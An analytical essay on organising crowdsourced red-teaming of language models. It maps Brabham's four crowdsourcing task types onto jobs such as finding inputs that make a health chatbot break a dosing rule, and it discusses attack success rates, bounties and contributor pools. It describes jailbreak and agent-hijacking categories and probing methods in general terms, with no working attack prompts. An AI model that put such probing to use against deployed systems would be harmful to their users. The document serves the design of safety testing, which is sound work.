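# Crowdsourced red-teaming of language models: matching Brabham's task types to the work, and where contributor quality breaks down

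## Crowdsourcing, red-teaming and bounties: the basic terms

Crowdsourced red-teaming is the practice of inviting people outside a company to make a language model misbehave and report how it failed. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. These models run chatbots and "agents" that browse, buy and send messages for their users. Crowdsourced red-teaming draws on two older internet practices: crowdsourcing, in which firms give tasks to strangers through an open call, and bug bounties, in which software makers pay outsiders for reporting faults.

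An open programme is a red-teaming exercise that outsiders may enter through a public call. The organiser is the company, institute or group that issues the call, sets the rules and judges the submissions. A contributor is anyone, paid or unpaid, who probes the model under those rules.

### What counts as crowdsourcing

The journalists Jeff Howe and Mark Robinson coined the word "crowdsourcing" in 2006, and people soon applied it to almost anything that large numbers of people did online. In *Using Crowdsourcing In Government*, the communication scholar Daren Brabham (2013) gave it a narrower definition, in which an online community voluntarily does a task that an organisation needs done, and both sides benefit. The community may gain money, recognition, self-esteem or a new skill. Voluntary work can be paid, so Brabham counts Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny jobs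 for small sums.

Brabham also requires that the organisation and the community share control. The stock example, which Brabham gave in an interview with Jenkins, *How Many People Does It Take to Redesign a Light Bulb?*, is the T-shirt company Threadless. The company supplies a template and prints the winning designs, while its members draw the designs and vote on them. Brabham classes Mountain Dew's public vote on three new flavours as market research, because the company had already invented them. Wikipedia doesn't qualify either, because its volunteers direct the work themselves. An open red-teaming programme meets the condition because the organiser chooses the model and defines what counts as a failure, and the contributors decide what to try.

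Several other ways of learning about a model's failures fall outside the definition. A company that searches its users' chat logs for bad answers is collecting data passively. Brabham draws this line with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from the search queries of people who hadn't been asked to help and didn't know they were helping. A hired in-house team knows what it is doing, but it works under management's direction, at the top-down end of Brabham's scale.

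Researchers often find failures on their own and post them on social media without responding to any call. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI failures and found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. The paper suggests that this contributes to the public posting. Disputes can follow when nobody has agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence. In one that SecurityWeek covered, a researcher shared examples of apparent failures in Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

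The boundary of what counts as crowdsourcing is a convention, and Brabham concedes in *Looking at Crowdsourcing's Big Picture with Daren Brabham* that many people disagree with his. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Crowdsourcing, by Daren C. Brabham* thought the details could be debated at length. For example, Brabham defines crowdsourcing as happening only online, so a strict reading would exclude a red-teaming event in a conference hall. This matters little here, because people in the hall still answer an open call and choose their own line of attack. The more useful ideas for red-teaming are shared control and Brabham's four task types, which sort crowdsourcing by the problem to be solved.

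### From attempt to finding

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use "red teaming" broadly, for any probing of a generative AI system for undesirable behaviour. Longpre and colleagues use policy to determine what counts as undesirable. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident, by their definition, is a real event that has already done harm or broken a policy, so a flaw can exist for months before it harms anyone.

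For example, an online shop has an assistant bot that can issue refunds. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and refers every other request to staff. Before launch, it invites the public to test a copy of the bot with made-up orders. One contributor poses as a customer who wants a refund for a kettle delivered three months ago, which the bot should decline to give.

That conversation is one attempt. Most attempts end in a refusal, but suppose the bot pays the refund on the ninth. The attempt becomes a submission when the contributor sends the organiser the transcript and a note of the rule the bot broke. The organiser first triages submissions, quickly separating those worth full review from those to reject or send back, and then checks whether the submission is valid and new. It is invalid if the bot only promised to pass the request to staff, or if another clause of the policy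 allowed the refund. It is not new if someone else has already reported the same weakness. A submission that is both valid and new is a finding.

### Why "it broke" is a statement about frequency

With ordinary software, the same input under the same conditions usually produces the same fault, so one good demonstration is enough to establish it. A language model can give different outputs for the same input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a trained model's weights are fixed, and the same input always gives the same probability distribution over possible outputs. The user ordinarily sees a single draw from that distribution. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the draw. At zero, the model takes the most likely next piece of text at every step and should repeat itself exactly. In practice, small numerical differences can still change the output. These come from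 the hardware and from other requests the server is processing in the same batch.

Even at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time in the tests in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), and a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time. Outputs with different wording can still reflect the same decision to refuse or comply. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured changes in that decision by putting 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A separate model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, between 18 and 28% of the requests drew more than one label across all the combinations. The range was 5 to 12% at temperature zero alone and 13 to 24% at temperature one alone.

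Some of that variation comes from the labelling model, as Larsen acknowledges, and the models tested are far smaller than the ones leading companies sell. But larger and newer systems also vary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gave agents three tries at each analytical task, GPT-6 Astra gave consistent results on a group of tasks where GLM-5.3-Flash did not.

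Rabanser and colleagues score how consistent outcomes are on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. The score is 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Consistency is therefore separate from good behaviour, and a bot that gives out the kettle refund on every run still scores 1 on that task.

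Now suppose the shop's bot wrongly grants the refund in 2% of identical conversations. An organiser who replays the contributor's transcript once has a 98% chance of seeing a refusal, and may reject a true report. A contributor who has the same conversation *k* times independently gets at least one refund with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is now the chance of a refund in one conversation. For 50 tries, that is about 64%. So a contributor can correctly report a failure that the organiser then tries and fails to reproduce.

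*τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines, distinguishes two measures of success over repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An attacker needs only one success, so the shop needs its agent to refuse correctly every time. If the agent correctly refuses 98% of attacks and the attempts are independent, its chance of refusing 50 in a row is about 36%.

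### Single failures, systematic flaws and the attack success rate

A single failure is one prompt that produced one bad output, with no evidence of how often it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which turns up examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. The kettle transcript, for example, proves that the bot can pay out against policy, but the shop cannot tell from it how much money is at risk or what to repair.

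A systematic flaw is a failure that a body of evidence shows to recur across a class of inputs. To establish one, the contributor would repeat the kettle conversation, reword it, swap the kettle for a lamp or a pair of shoes, change the delivery date, and report how many conversations of each sort ended in a refund. If the bot refunds late returns in 30 out of 100 conversations, whatever the product, but never refunds orders that didn't exist, the shop knows that its bot sometimes fails to apply the return deadline.

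Larsen's data contain a real case of this kind. Of the 876 requests, 112 concerned copyrighted material. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that test, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, and about 46% of the answers to them complied fully. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the group boundaries are rough, and the self-harm group is small. Even so, a pattern across 112 requests supports a claim about a class of inputs, which a single transcript cannot do.

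The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts, under the programme's own definition of success. If contributors hold 400 conversations with a shop's bot and 12 end in an unauthorised refund, the rate is 3%.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published figures give the share of attack *goals* met, where a goal may count as met if any one of many tries succeeded. Suppose the 400 conversations were ten tries at getting a refund on each of 40 made-up orders, and the 12 refunds fell on eight of those orders. The same transcripts then give a success rate of 20% by goal, compared with 3% by conversation.

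The effect can be large in real studies too. An earlier study tried 160 supposedly harmful prompts once each on Llama 2 7B and reported success on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, counted a prompt as successful if any of its 50 answers was, and got 83%. The two studies used different temperatures and judging systems, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap, but the increase didn't come from better prompts.

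### Bug bounties and what AI companies took from them

A software bug bounty is a public offer to reward outsiders who report faults in a product. Fisher (2021), in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, traces the idea to 1983, when the firm Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. Few firms copied it, but in October 1995 Netscape offered cash and merchandise for bugs in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a sceptical mailing-list post, quotes rules requiring that the bug be new and that Netscape be able to reproduce it, with $1,000 for a severe security bug. Netscape wanted amateurs as well as experts to take part, and it decided which bugs were severe, according to *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, an Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review. Fisher says bounties took off in 2004, when the Mozilla Foundation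 began paying $500 for security bugs that its staff judged critical, under the terms in Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004).

AI companies adopted most of this arrangement, including the public call, the list of what is in scope and the organiser as judge, but they had to change the reproduction requirement. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its existing one for security (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, whereas Netscape's test was simply whether a fault could be reproduced. The threshold makes reports easier to check, since a fault that appears half the time will show up within five replays about 97% of the time.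 It would also exclude the 2% kettle fault, even though a shop that received 10,000 late refund requests could expect to pay about 200 of them.

OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, but handles certain kinds in private campaigns. It may consider rewarding flaws outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix. These criteria describe conventional software bugs, and many model failures do not meet them.

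Open programmes come in four main formats:

- A live event gathers contributors in one place for a few hours or days. The software precedent is Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began at a security conference in 2007.
- An online contest runs on a hosted platform for a fixed period and awards prizes. The security company Gray Swan opened one with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.
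- A standing bounty stays open and pays for accepted reports as they arrive. The most OpenAI will pay has reached six figures, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.
- Paid piecework splits the probing into small tasks at a set price each, in the manner of Mechanical Turk.

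## Choosing the task type: Brabham's four kinds of crowdsourcing applied to red-teaming

An organiser who has settled on a live event or a standing bounty still has to decide what to ask contributors to do. Contributors could look for a way around a particular rule, report bad answers they have already seen, or sort answers the organiser has collected. These tasks call for different people, instructions and rewards. Brabham's four task types help to tell them apart, and an organiser can use them before choosing a website or setting a prize.

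### The decision tree

Brabham arranges the types as a decision tree. The organisation first decides whether its problem is one of managing information, where people must find or make sense of knowledge that already exists, or of generating ideas, where they must come up with something new.

For an information problem, the choice of task type depends on where the information is. If it is scattered outside the organisation, Brabham recommends *knowledge discovery and management*, in which the crowd finds the information and reports it in a common format. If the organisation already has the information but has too much of it to process, Brabham recommends *distributed human intelligence tasking*, in which the organisation splits the material into small pieces and many people each process a few.

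An organisation with an ideas problem should use *broadcast search* if evidence can settle which answer is right. This means publicising the problem widely to reach the few people who can solve it. If the answer is a matter of taste or public support, the organisation should use *peer-vetted creative production*, in which the crowd both proposes solutions and chooses among them.

Brabham illustrates knowledge discovery with Peer to Patent. In 2007 the US Patent and Trademark Office had more applications than its staff could properly check. Examiners decide whether an invention is new by looking for "prior art", evidence that somebody has already made it. The office and New York Law School put a small sample of applications online and asked volunteers to search for prior art. More than 2,600 people reviewed over 200 applications, and the office used their reports to reject at least one claim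 in 18 of those applications.

The example for distributed human intelligence tasking is a proposal for transcribing the 1940 US Census. The Census Bureau had released scans of the handwritten records, which software couldn't read. Researchers suggested cutting the scans into snippets and paying people a few cents to type out a dozen words.

Brabham's best-known case of broadcast search is a 2009–2010 NASA contest on InnoCentive, a website where organisations post scientific problems. NASA offered $30,000 for an algorithm to predict solar flares, and a retired radio engineer won.

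Threadless, the T-shirt company, is the classic case of peer-vetted production. Brabham helped test the same idea on public transport with Next Stop Design, a competition to design a bus-stop shelter for a transit hub in Utah. Nearly 3,200 people registered, submitting 260 designs and casting more than 10,000 votes on one another's work, with no prize offered.

### One chatbot, four jobs

Brabham wrote for public managers, and no published study appears to apply his four types to red-teaming. The matches proposed here therefore rest on argument, and one way to test them is to take a single system through the tree several times.

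Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot that gives health advice. One of its written rules is that the bot must never tell users to change the dose of a prescribed medicine.

The company wants to know whether anyone can get the bot to break that rule. Nobody has a list of inputs that would do it, so somebody has to think of an input that works, which makes this a problem of ideas. The rule is explicit, so anyone can read the conversation and see whether the bot told the user to change a dose. These two answers lead through the tree to broadcast search. Because the bot's answers vary from run to run, the company also has to state how often the failure must recur before it counts.

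Brabham attributes the successes of broadcast search partly to marginality. People at the edge of a field, or low in an organisation's ranks, can bring experience and methods that insiders lack. A carer who sorts a relative's pills every morning might think of a mix-up over doses that a software engineer would not. Evidence from AI contests is mixed. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) surveyed contests that pay outsiders to find unfair behaviour in AI systems, and found that most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. But several of those contests asked for code or a trained model, which would favour such winners however good the ideas of people from other fields were. The organisers of one contest, run by Twitter, did note entries from people with no expertise in machine learning.

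The company also wants to hear about bad answers that people get in ordinary use, perhaps during a trial with a few thousand patients. These failures have already happened, and the users who saw them each know a little, so the tree leads to knowledge discovery and management. A close model is Did You Feel It?, a US Geological Survey website where people report where they felt an earthquake and how strong the shaking felt. The agency combines these reports with sensor readings, which can't fully capture an earthquake's effects. The chatbot company has conversation logs instead of sensors, but it can't tell from a log that the bot contradicted what the user's doctor said the day before. The company can ask for that on a report form, along with the question, the answer and the date.

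Ordinary users can report only what they recognise as a failure. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) lists several online crowd searches, including for missing people and endangered wildlife, and observes that non-experts can do such work only if the target is broadly recognisable. A patient can tell that the bot misread a question or gave a dead phone number, but is unlikely to notice a plausible but wrong dose. The company could ask pharmacists and nurses to watch for such errors. Peer to Patent is a precedent for recruiting skilled people to this type of task.

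By now the company has, say, 20,000 answers from its own tests and the trial, and wants a label on each. Because the answers already exist and people can judge each one separately, labeling them is distributed human intelligence tasking. This type of task works best when the question is narrow. Most readers can decide whether an answer tells the user to change a dose, but it takes a pharmacist to judge whether the new dose would be dangerous.

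Brabham recommends this method for work that people do better or more efficiently than computers, but that condition is now harder to meet. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge the results. If the company uses a model this way, it may need people mainly to check a sample of the labels and settle doubtful cases.

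Finally, the company has to decide which answers count as harmful in cases its rules don't cover. The bot might give an accurate calorie count to a teenager on a diet, or suggest breathing exercises to someone who may need to see a doctor about anxiety. No test can show whether those answers are acceptable. Brabham counts policy proposals among the problems that depend on taste or public support, so the tree leads to peer-vetted creative production. Users would suggest rules and vote on them.

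This last match is only partial. Some of the disagreement will be about facts, and a majority vote wouldn't make an answer safe if it would lead someone to take a toxic dose. The company also remains responsible for its bot, so it can't hand over the decision entirely.

A single programme may include all four jobs. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some had only prompt writers, while others had separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. Brabham gives similar advice about journalism in the interview with Jenkins. He says online crowds have struggled to write whole news stories, but they can assemble scattered facts or search an archive for a reporter who does the writing.

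Splitting the work also carries a risk, which Brabham illustrates with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The FBI asked the public to send in photographs and videos, a clear case of knowledge discovery. Meanwhile, Reddit and 4chan users searched images of the scene for suspects without direction from investigators and falsely accused people. Brabham suggests that the police could host both jobs on one platform, where they would set specific questions and publicly rule out bad leads. In the chatbot programme, the company likewise needs to give labellers a specific question and correct mistaken reports before they spread.

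### Does a contributor find a flaw or invent it?

One objection is that a flaw exists before anyone reports it, so every red-teaming job seems to be a search for existing information, and the attack on the dosing rule would belong under knowledge discovery. Peer to Patent strengthens this objection because its volunteers did serious, time-consuming work to find something hidden, as a skilled attacker does, and Brabham still classes it as knowledge discovery. So the difficulty of a search can't distinguish the two types.

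Prior existence doesn't separate them either. Brabham treats NASA's solar flare contest as a search for ideas, even though the regularities that make flares predictable existed before the retired engineer wrote an algorithm. A better test is whether anybody has already recorded or witnessed the thing. Prior art is in an old patent, article or product, and a volunteer with access to every archive would eventually find it. A patient's bad experience is in a chat log or the patient's memory. But an input that defeats the dosing rule may not be recorded anywhere until a contributor writes it, so the contributor finds the flaw by inventing a demonstration of it.

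This test leaves some borderline cases. Contributors often reuse or adapt inputs others have published, and trying a known input on a new bot is closer to looking something up. If the company mainly wants to know which published failures also affect its own bot, it can run that part of the work as knowledge discovery and collect the results in a common format.

The choice of type affects how the company treats contributors. Brabham suggests publicly honouring the winners of an ideas contest, and says a mass thank-you may be enough for building a shared resource. If the company ran its user reports as a contest and rewarded only the most striking, few patients would report a dull, common error, even if it affected more people than any other. If it asked for attacks on the dosing rule through a form and offered only a thank-you note, the few people able to break the rule might not bother.

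### When one answer isn't enough

NASA needed only one formula, so most of the other entries lost their value once it had a good one. The chatbot company wants as many different ways of breaking the rule as contributors can find, because repairing the weakness behind the first successful attack may leave others in place.

Schenk and Guittard (2011), in *Towards a characterization of crowdsourcing practices*, build their own typology around this difference. In selective crowdsourcing, an organisation chooses one contribution and generally pays only the winner. In integrative crowdsourcing, it pools complementary contributions, as OpenStreetMap does with geographic data from volunteers. Schenk and Guittard associate pooling with simple tasks and selection with complex ones, such as solving a research problem, while creative tasks can use either. Skilled red-teaming fits neither pairing, because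 it is complex work whose results the organiser wants to pool.

That combination is expensive to run because a successful attack may take rare skill and many failed attempts, so contributors will want the chance of a substantial reward. Schenk and Guittard point out that pooled contributions from different people may also be redundant or incompatible, and they recommend fixing a data format in advance. A format makes submissions comparable, but the organiser still has to decide whether two of them describe the same weakness.

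Broadcast search can be extended to finding many answers. Another of Brabham's examples is the White House's SAVE Award, which drew more than 56,000 cost-cutting ideas from federal employees in its first few years. The best idea won a prize, and the White House also publicised other top ideas, since more than one way of saving money can be useful.

An organiser can also reward variety directly. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs AI contests, did so in a 2024 contest that Kucenko and colleagues describe. Beginners looked for gaps in a dataset from an earlier red-teaming event, proposed new categories to fill them, and wrote five prompts for each category. Staff graded the entries on how many violations the prompts produced and how diverse they were. A contestant who found one weakness and kept rewording the same prompt would have scored poorly for diversity.

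The wording of the call also limits variety. Feffer and colleagues found instructions ranging from an open request to make an AI behave badly to a single named risk area, and argue that instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can find. Brabham advises organisers to pose a specific problem, because answers to a broad question are varied and hard to compare. For the chatbot, a brief about doses gives the company submissions it can check, but will rarely reveal a kind of failure that nobody there has thought of. To find such failures, the company needs several briefs or the reports from ordinary use.

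A contest that nobody wins is also harder to interpret in red-teaming. NASA would have known that it still lacked a formula if nobody had solved its problem, but if nobody breaks the dosing rule, the company can't tell whether the bot is sound or the right person never entered.

### Paying people to write prompts

Some organisers pay crowdworkers by the piece to write prompts that might draw bad answers from a model. These workers produce new material, so the task doesn't fit Brabham's definition of distributed human intelligence tasking, in which the crowd processes material that the organisation already holds. A company that asks 500 people for ten awkward health questions each, for example, gets 5,000 new prompts. The task does resemble distributed human intelligence tasking in that the work comes in small units and many people do it for modest pay.

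Brabham's own examples do not cleanly separate distributed tasking from work that asks people for new contributions. One of the cases under distributed tasking is an experimental system for predicting people's body weight and electricity use. Participants entered their own figures and answered questions about their habits, but they also wrote new questions for others to answer, which the system used to refine its predictions.

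Organisciak and Twidale's *Design Facets of Crowdsourcing* draws a clearer distinction for this purpose, between "generative" work, which produces something new, and "reactive" work, which responds to something that exists. Writing prompts is generative and labelling answers is reactive, even if one website pays the same people for both. The organiser has to check the two differently. Several people can label the same answer, and disagreement among them suggests that somebody made a mistake or that the question was unclear. Two people who write different prompts haven't disagreed, so the organiser has to run each prompt and look at the result.

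Prompt-writing's place in the tree depends on why the company wants the prompts. If it wants an input that breaks the dosing rule, it is running a broadcast search with small guaranteed payments. If it wants a broad sample of how patients ask about medicines, each writer is reporting something they already know, and the job is closer to knowledge discovery. Piecework is a way of hiring people, and an organiser can use it for more than one type of problem.

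### Votes on harm, and the record of bias bounties

Peer-vetted production requires the organiser to let the crowd choose, and Brabham records several public votes that embarrassed their sponsors. After the 2008 US election, Barack Obama's team invited policy proposals for a "Citizen's Briefing Book". The public cast more than 1.4 million votes on 44,000 proposals, and the winning ideas included legalising marijuana and revoking the Church of Scientology's tax exemption. The comedian Stephen Colbert hijacked contests to name a Hungarian bridge and a module of the International Space Station, and both sponsors overrode the result.

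The naming contests show that an organised group can capture an open vote. None of these cases is good evidence that crowds judge badly, because the voters may have wanted what they voted for. In red-teaming, capture would be a greater risk if severe findings earned more money, because contributors would gain by voting to rate their own findings as severe.

In an opposing example from Brabham, the food company Heinz invited the public to make ketchup advertisements in 2007, then paid an advertising agency to sift through the bad ones and still didn't find a winner. Brabham is sure that the online community would have done better. That is speculation, but Heinz did pay for the sifting, and organisers of open red-teaming programmes face a similar cost. Contributors could help sort submissions even if they had no say over the final judgement.

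Kucenko and colleagues' survey of bias bounty contests gives closer evidence on how organisers deal with disputed harms. It found five programmes, all run by US-based organisations and launched between 2021 and 2024. Each contest offered between $7,000 and $24,000 in total prizes. One researcher did the search, in English, in November 2024, so it may have missed some programmes and doesn't cover later ones. Twitter was the only company in the survey to offer a bias bounty on its own AI tool, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would run such programmes in 2022.

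The survey doesn't describe contributors voting on what was harmful in any of the five bounties. Twitter appointed four judges. Humane Intelligence had staff grade some entries and scored others against test data. Bugcrowd, a company that connects security researchers with clients, ranks findings on its own severity scale. Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit, asked contestants to build a model that labelled faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group, and scored the models on measures such as accuracy, so nobody had to decide what was harmful. That is broadcast search in its usual form, although it was called a bounty. The organisers' preference for judges and rubrics doesn't prove that voting would have failed, since nobody tried it.

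Twitter's contest shows that judges can have trouble assessing severity too. In 2020 users complained that the software Twitter used to crop image previews was racially biased. The next year Twitter released the model and its code, and gave contestants a week to demonstrate harms. Contestants graded their own entries on a rubric before the judges did. Scores were based partly on how many people a harm affected, with more points for larger numbers. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged contestants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores, which would have shown how the judges applied the rubric.

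A popular vote would have the same weakness. Suppose the health bot gives dangerous advice to people with a disease that affects one user in 10,000. If the company asks 5,000 randomly chosen users to vote on which failures matter most, there is about a 61% chance that none of them has the disease. Whether it uses judges or votes, the company needs a rule that any sufficiently serious harm gets attention, however few people it affects.

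Some critics think the organiser shouldn't be the judge at all. Kucenko and colleagues summarise a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties. The workshop's report describes a conflict of interest when companies run bounties on their own systems, and argues that bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them. Kucenko and colleagues themselves propose only case studies in which companies and users design a bounty together, and they concede that companies might see even this as an extra burden.

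A written policy can remove part of the dispute before a contest begins. In 2024 the US Department of Defense asked the public to find language-model outputs that discriminated against protected classes, which are groups defined by traits such as age, gender or sexual orientation. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first prize for showing, among other things, that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Contestants and judges could still argue about individual outputs, but they didn't have to decide which groups mattered. This is a reason for the chatbot company to settle what counts as harmful before it asks anyone to search for failures, because each rule it writes turns some questions of opinion into questions that contributors can answer with a transcript.

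The company can involve the public in writing those rules without handing over control. Brabham recommends sharing the decision. The crowd can draw up a shortlist from which the organisation chooses, the organisation can draw up a shortlist from which the crowd chooses, or a jury of citizens, experts and staff can decide alongside a weighted public vote. The organisation should announce the arrangement beforehand and keep to it. For the health bot, clinicians could settle the factual questions, and patients, including some with rare conditions, could propose and rank rules for the rest.

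*In Search of Ambiguity* proposes a narrower role for the crowd. Crowdworkers look for examples that the labelling guidelines leave unclear, and the organiser then labels only those. Patients could do this with the bot's draft rules. They might raise a case like the dieting teenager, and the company would have to rule on it.

### Do other typologies do better?

*How to Work a Crowd* (Prpic, Shukla and colleagues, 2017) classifies crowdsourcing by whether the organisation wants objective facts or subjective opinions, and by whether it combines contributions as they arrive or evaluates them first. Combining objective contributions is "micro-task" crowdsourcing, and combining opinions is "crowd voting". If the organisation evaluates contributions first, the work is "solution crowdsourcing" when they are objective and "idea crowdsourcing" when they are subjective.

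This scheme separates two kinds of labelling that Brabham's tree does not distinguish. A worker labelling the bot's answers might use the same screen and button for both. Judging whether an answer tells the user to change a dose is a micro-task, and if one labeller in five disagrees with the rest, that person has probably made a mistake. Judging whether the answer is harmful is closer to a vote, and the one who disagrees may have a reasonable objection that is lost when only the majority label is kept.

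Prpic and colleagues also describe Threadless differently from Brabham. They say the company's staff choose which designs to print, while Brabham says the company prints the designs that members rate highest. The chatbot company likewise has to settle who makes the final decision about harm.

However, their scheme has no separate category for knowledge discovery. If the company checks patients' reports before using them, those reports count as solution crowdsourcing, like NASA's contest. The company would then overlook a practical difference between patients, who already know about their bad experiences, and attackers, who have to devise something new.

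Geiger, Seedorf and colleagues, in *Managing the crowd*, classify crowdsourcing by its process rather than by the problem to be solved. As Organisciak and Twidale summarise it, their taxonomy covers how the organiser preselects contributors, whether contributors can see one another's work, how the organiser combines the contributions, and how it pays for them. The taxonomy is a useful checklist once the organiser has chosen a task, but it doesn't help with choosing one.

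*Crowdsourcing Information Systems* (Geiger, Rosemann and colleagues, 2012) instead divides systems into four kinds by their function in an organisation. *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (2013) surveys the field and lists four functions that a crowd can perform: rating, creation, processing and solving. Paid prompt-writing fits easily under creation, so a list of functions classifies it better than Brabham's tree does.

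The table applies three of the typologies to the chatbot company's jobs.

| Job | Brabham | Prpic and colleagues | Schenk and Guittard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an input that defeats a stated rule | Broadcast search | Solution crowdsourcing | Complex task, but with pooled results |
| Gather failures met in ordinary use | Knowledge discovery and management | Micro-task, or solution crowdsourcing if staff check the reports first | Simple task, pooled |
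| Write prompts for pay | Depends on the purpose of the prompts | Micro-task, or solution crowdsourcing if staff test the prompts first | Simple task, pooled |
| Label thousands of outputs | Distributed human intelligence tasking | Micro-task for facts, crowd voting for opinions | Simple task, pooled |
| Decide which outputs count as harmful | Peer-vetted creative production, in part | Idea crowdsourcing, then crowd voting | No clear place |

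Schenk and Guittard put three of the five jobs in one category, which is too coarse for an organiser who has to recruit patients for one job and labellers for another. Brabham's tree separates the jobs better because it sorts them first by where the answer will come from and what would make it right. Its main omission is whether the organiser will pick one contribution or pool many, a distinction that Schenk and Guittard do make. For the attack on the dosing rule, the tree would lead the company to write a precise brief and issue a wide call. Schenk and Guittard's distinction would then show that the company should reward every distinct weakness, not only the best entry.

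## Choosing contributors: open crowds, screened experts and automated attackers

The company behind the health chatbot must now decide who may answer its briefs. It could accept anyone, invite regular contributors from a bounty platform, recruit specialists and check their credentials, pay crowdworkers, or run an automated attacker against the chatbot. These pools differ in which problems they find and how much checking the organiser must do, so many programmes use more than one.

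### Who is available, and at what cost

A programme open to anyone spends little on recruitment and may attract people the organiser would never have thought to invite, but staff then have to read whatever arrives. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) combined a wide call with invited expertise. It opened a challenge on stereotypes in language models in November 2024 with an event for 54 specialists in culture, language and similar fields from nine Asian countries (IMDA, 2025). More than 350 people took part in the whole challenge (Singapore AISI, *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025).

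Regulars on a bounty platform already know how to attack a model and write up the result. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past a system for blocking jailbreaks. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had attacked language models before, and some never became active. Applicants can easily overstate their experience, so an organiser might also ask for a past report or check their reputation score on a platform.

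Specialists cost more per hour, though a small group can be affordable. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) recruited 27 verified doctors from the UK and the US through the research platform Prolific to rate a chatbot's replies on mental health. Their 31 sessions cost about $2,000, at $65 each. The researchers planned to exclude any doctor whose scores barely varied, a sign of inattention, or who had seen too narrow a range of replies, but nobody failed either check. Checking for a medical licence and attention is a good way to screen people who judge answers, but it doesn't show whether a doctor can make a chatbot fail.

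Bringing in such people still seems unusual. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although a few had on other projects.

Crowdworkers are quick to hire, and the organiser can buy roughly as many conversations as it wants. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 a conversation. Anthropic did not know its workers' areas of expertise. Some asked the model about explosives or drugs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

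An automated attacker is a program, often itself a language model, that writes attempts, reads the replies and revises its attempts. It can repeat an attempt hundreds of times to measure how often it succeeds, which few people would be willing to do. The organiser pays for the computing and for someone to check the results.

### Do outsiders solve what insiders can't?

A study of InnoCentive, the website that hosted NASA's solar flare contest, gives statistical support to Brabham's argument that people at the edge of a field can succeed where its insiders fail. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examined 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on the site. The companies' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them.

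InnoCentive sent the problems to a network of up to 80,000 people, with no screening beyond a short registration form. More than 14,000 of them opened at least one full problem statement, and 993 submitted a solution. The companies judged the entries without knowing who had written them. They declared 49 problems solved, with winning entries from 59 people.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and got 320 complete replies, including 39 from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own field, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). People who enter a contest differ from people who look at the problem and leave, so the analysis first modelled who submitted a solution and then, allowing for that, who won. Each point further from the solver's own field went with a 3.3% higher chance of winning. Women had a 23.4% higher chance of winning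 than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted this, reasoning that science has tended to keep women out of its inner circle, which may leave them with different approaches to a problem.

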